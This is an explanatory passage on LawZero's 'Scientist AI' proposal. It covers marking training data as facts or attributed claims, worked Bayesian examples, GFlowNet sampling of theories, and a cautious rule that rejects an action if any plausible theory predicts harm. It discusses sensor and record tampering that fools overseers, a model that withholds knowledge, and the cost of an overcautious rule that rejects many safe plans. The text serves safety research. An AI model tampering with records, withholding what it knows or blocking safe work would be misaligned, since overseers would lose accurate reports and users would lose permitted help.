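Bengio's nonprofit institute, LawZero, has since described a way to mark the training data, called contextualization, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements are written as facts. Everything else is written as a "communication act", which records who said something, where and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly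 accelerating upward, instead of giving the claim alone. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim is false.

People query the trained model by entering a statement in the format reserved for facts. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the model gives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05.

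Outside mathematics and the sciences, few statements qualify as verified facts, so the model might never learn to use the factual form there. The 2026 design therefore also requires the model to include "X is true" among the variables it uses to explain any record stating that someone claimed X. This gives the factual form a training signal in every field where people make claims. The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

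### What one sentence is worth

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a speaker makes it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is true once the speaker has made it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.45}{0.75} = 0.6$$

The sentence is weak evidence because the speaker would often have said it even if it were false. If ten such speakers made the claim independently, each would multiply the odds by 1.5 and the probability would reach 0.98, but it would stay at 0.6 if nine had copied the first. The model therefore also has to infer who copied whom. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a flood of web pages calling the Earth flat would teach the model about the people who wrote them without necessarily changing the probability it assigns to the Earth being flat, but this depends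 on the model not treating the pages as independent evidence.

The speaker's reliability is usually unknown too. Suppose a reliable speaker makes the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, while an unreliable speaker makes it 90% of the time whether or not it is true. If both kinds of speaker are equally common, the average rates are 90% and 60%, as before.

| Speaker | Claim | Prior | Chance of making the claim | Posterior |
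|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Reliable | False | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Unreliable | True | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Unreliable | False | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The claim still has a probability of 0.6, but "reliable speaker, true claim" and "unreliable speaker, false claim" fit the text equally well.

Verified facts can help separate what people say from what is true. If a measurement shows that another of the speaker's claims is false, the probability that the speaker is reliable falls from 0.40 to 0.18, and the probability that the original claim is true falls to 0.55. If the speaker instead had the chance to make a claim known to be false and didn't, the probability that the speaker is reliable rises to 0.82, and the probability that the original claim is true rises to 0.71.

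But giving truth its own variable doesn't supply the missing evidence about its value. Suppose that under one theory, the people who watch the diamond vault are right about everything, and under another, they are right about everything except perfect fakes, which nobody can check. Both theories give every record in the data the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives.

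### Keeping several theories at once

The Scientist AI is meant to handle this by keeping all the plausible theories instead of picking one. Each theory gets a weight proportional to its prior times the probability it assigns to the data. The prior favors short theories by halving with each extra bit needed to describe them. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers by weight. If two theories with equal weight put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.9 and 0.1, the system should answer 0.5, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory and give its answer with too much confidence.

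Nobody can list all the theories, so the system has to sample them. Bengio and colleagues suggest building on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object through a series of choices and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. Here the object is a theory and the reward is its prior times its fit to the data. If three theories have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a fully trained GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a method that maximises reward would return only the first. Training requires a way to score any proposed theory, but it doesn't require examples of correct theories or a sum over all possible ones. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had used these samplers only for short theories in narrow domains.

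This is a different source of diversity from DivDis or ACE. Those methods push heads to differ by a chosen amount, and a second rule qualifies if it fits the source labels, however contrived it is. A posterior sampler has no target for disagreement. If all the plausible theories give the same answer, so will the samples. If a contrived rule takes 20 bits more to describe than a simple one that fits equally well, the sampler draws it about a million times less often. (There may be a million such rules, though, in which case they turn up about as often as the simple one between them.)

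The prior also brings back simplicity bias. Suppose the rule that recognises the background is 10 bits shorter than the rule that recognises cows, and both fit every labeled photograph. The sampler will then draw the cow rule about once in 1,025 attempts. ACE would at least push one head away from the background, because the user has said that the two features conflict in some of the target photographs. The posterior reflects that information only if someone includes it in the prior or the data.

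### How assertion could still replace truth

Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that the data will usually favor theories that include facts. People's beliefs tend to have causes in the world, so a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain both what many people wrote in many languages and what instruments measured. A theory that includes only claims has to explain each one separately. They treat this as an assumption that researchers should test.

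The argument is convincing when people have independent evidence. It is much weaker when a fake is perfect, because "the camera shows a diamond" explains everyone's claims just as well as "the diamond is there". If the records contain no evidence of people's mistakes, more data can't compensate for a theory's extra length, just as it can't when features are completely correlated.

Even if the exact posterior kept both theories, an approximate sampler might miss one. Bengio and colleagues compare the sampler to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. If the sampler never proposes a theory, its training may not reveal the omission.

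Suppose there are two theories about a vault. Under the first, the claims about the vault are accurate and there is a 1% chance that the diamond is gone. Under the second, the camera is compromised and the chance is 95%. With equal weights, the correct average is 48%. A sampler that has missed the second theory reports 1%, so it treats the claims as true.

Limited computing power creates a related bias. If a theory takes a lot of computation to run, the system will tend to approximate the theory's predictions badly and underestimate how well it fits the data. Bengio and colleagues see this as a benefit, because the system would use chemistry for large molecules instead of intractable equations from quantum physics. But a theory in which people simply saw what was there probably also takes less computation than one that follows a subtle attack through the camera's memory, so the bias would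 favour it.

The 2025 paper suggests giving the system every existing scientific theory as a starting point. That would keep the sampler from overlooking ideas that people have already had, but it could still overlook a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

The 2026 rule prevents the model from leaving out the variable "X is true", but the variable could still acquire the wrong meaning. For instance, the model might learn to assign it a high probability whenever experts claim X. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language doesn't guarantee the intended meaning. They expect the variable's connections to paraphrases, contradictions and measurements to keep its meaning correct, and they suggest testing the model with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. Such tests would expose a model that gives the same answer to both, but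 they could miss one that treats as fact whatever an ideally informed person would conclude, because that conclusion can differ from what any actual speaker said.

No published experiment seems to test whether assertion replaces truth in such a model. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. A small test could use the quirky models' questions, with Alice's and Bob's answers marked as claims and only the answers to easy questions verified. The researcher would then ask the hard questions in the factual form and see whether the model follows the truth or one of the speakers.

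The 2026 paper says the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network may hold information it can't express in words. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That is true only if the factual form keeps its intended meaning.

### Guarding against the worst plausible theory

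Averaging can hide a serious risk if the theory that predicts it has a low weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious rule, which is to judge an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The system rejects the action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold under any remaining theory.

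| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is about 0.06, so a system that used the average with a threshold of 0.10 would allow this action. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cautious rule keeps A, B and C and rejects the action because the risk is 0.40 under C. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also keeps D.

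If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule never drops the true theory, so the highest risk estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true risk. Unlike the average, this bound doesn't require the true theory to have most of the weight.

The rule can also help with a pair of theories that resemble truth and assertion. In one theory, a variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that someone has recorded harm. The data can't separate them while the records are accurate, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can avoid the first act of tampering without knowing which theory is right. If tampering happens anyway, the false records become evidence against the correct theory. For example, if the correct theory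 gave a 99% chance that the record would show harm and the other theory gave 1%, one record showing no harm would make the correct theory 99 times less likely relative to the other.

The main drawback is that the system may reject many safe actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion, so the most profitable actions were also dangerous. With $\alpha$ near 0, the rule blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

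A 95% guarantee in this game would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, because each theory has a prior of only 1/1,024. For realistic theories, $\alpha$ would have to be far smaller. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a 100-bit theory starts with a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the rule would have to account for almost any conceivable danger.

More data won't always help, because some simple theories that predict harm from safe actions can fit any amount of it. One example is the overcautious reporter, which answers "no" to every plan that people can't understand. The cautious rule would keep this theory and therefore reject all those plans. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behavior, but this could rule out the theory only if the mentor's plans were also too complicated for the people judging them to understand.
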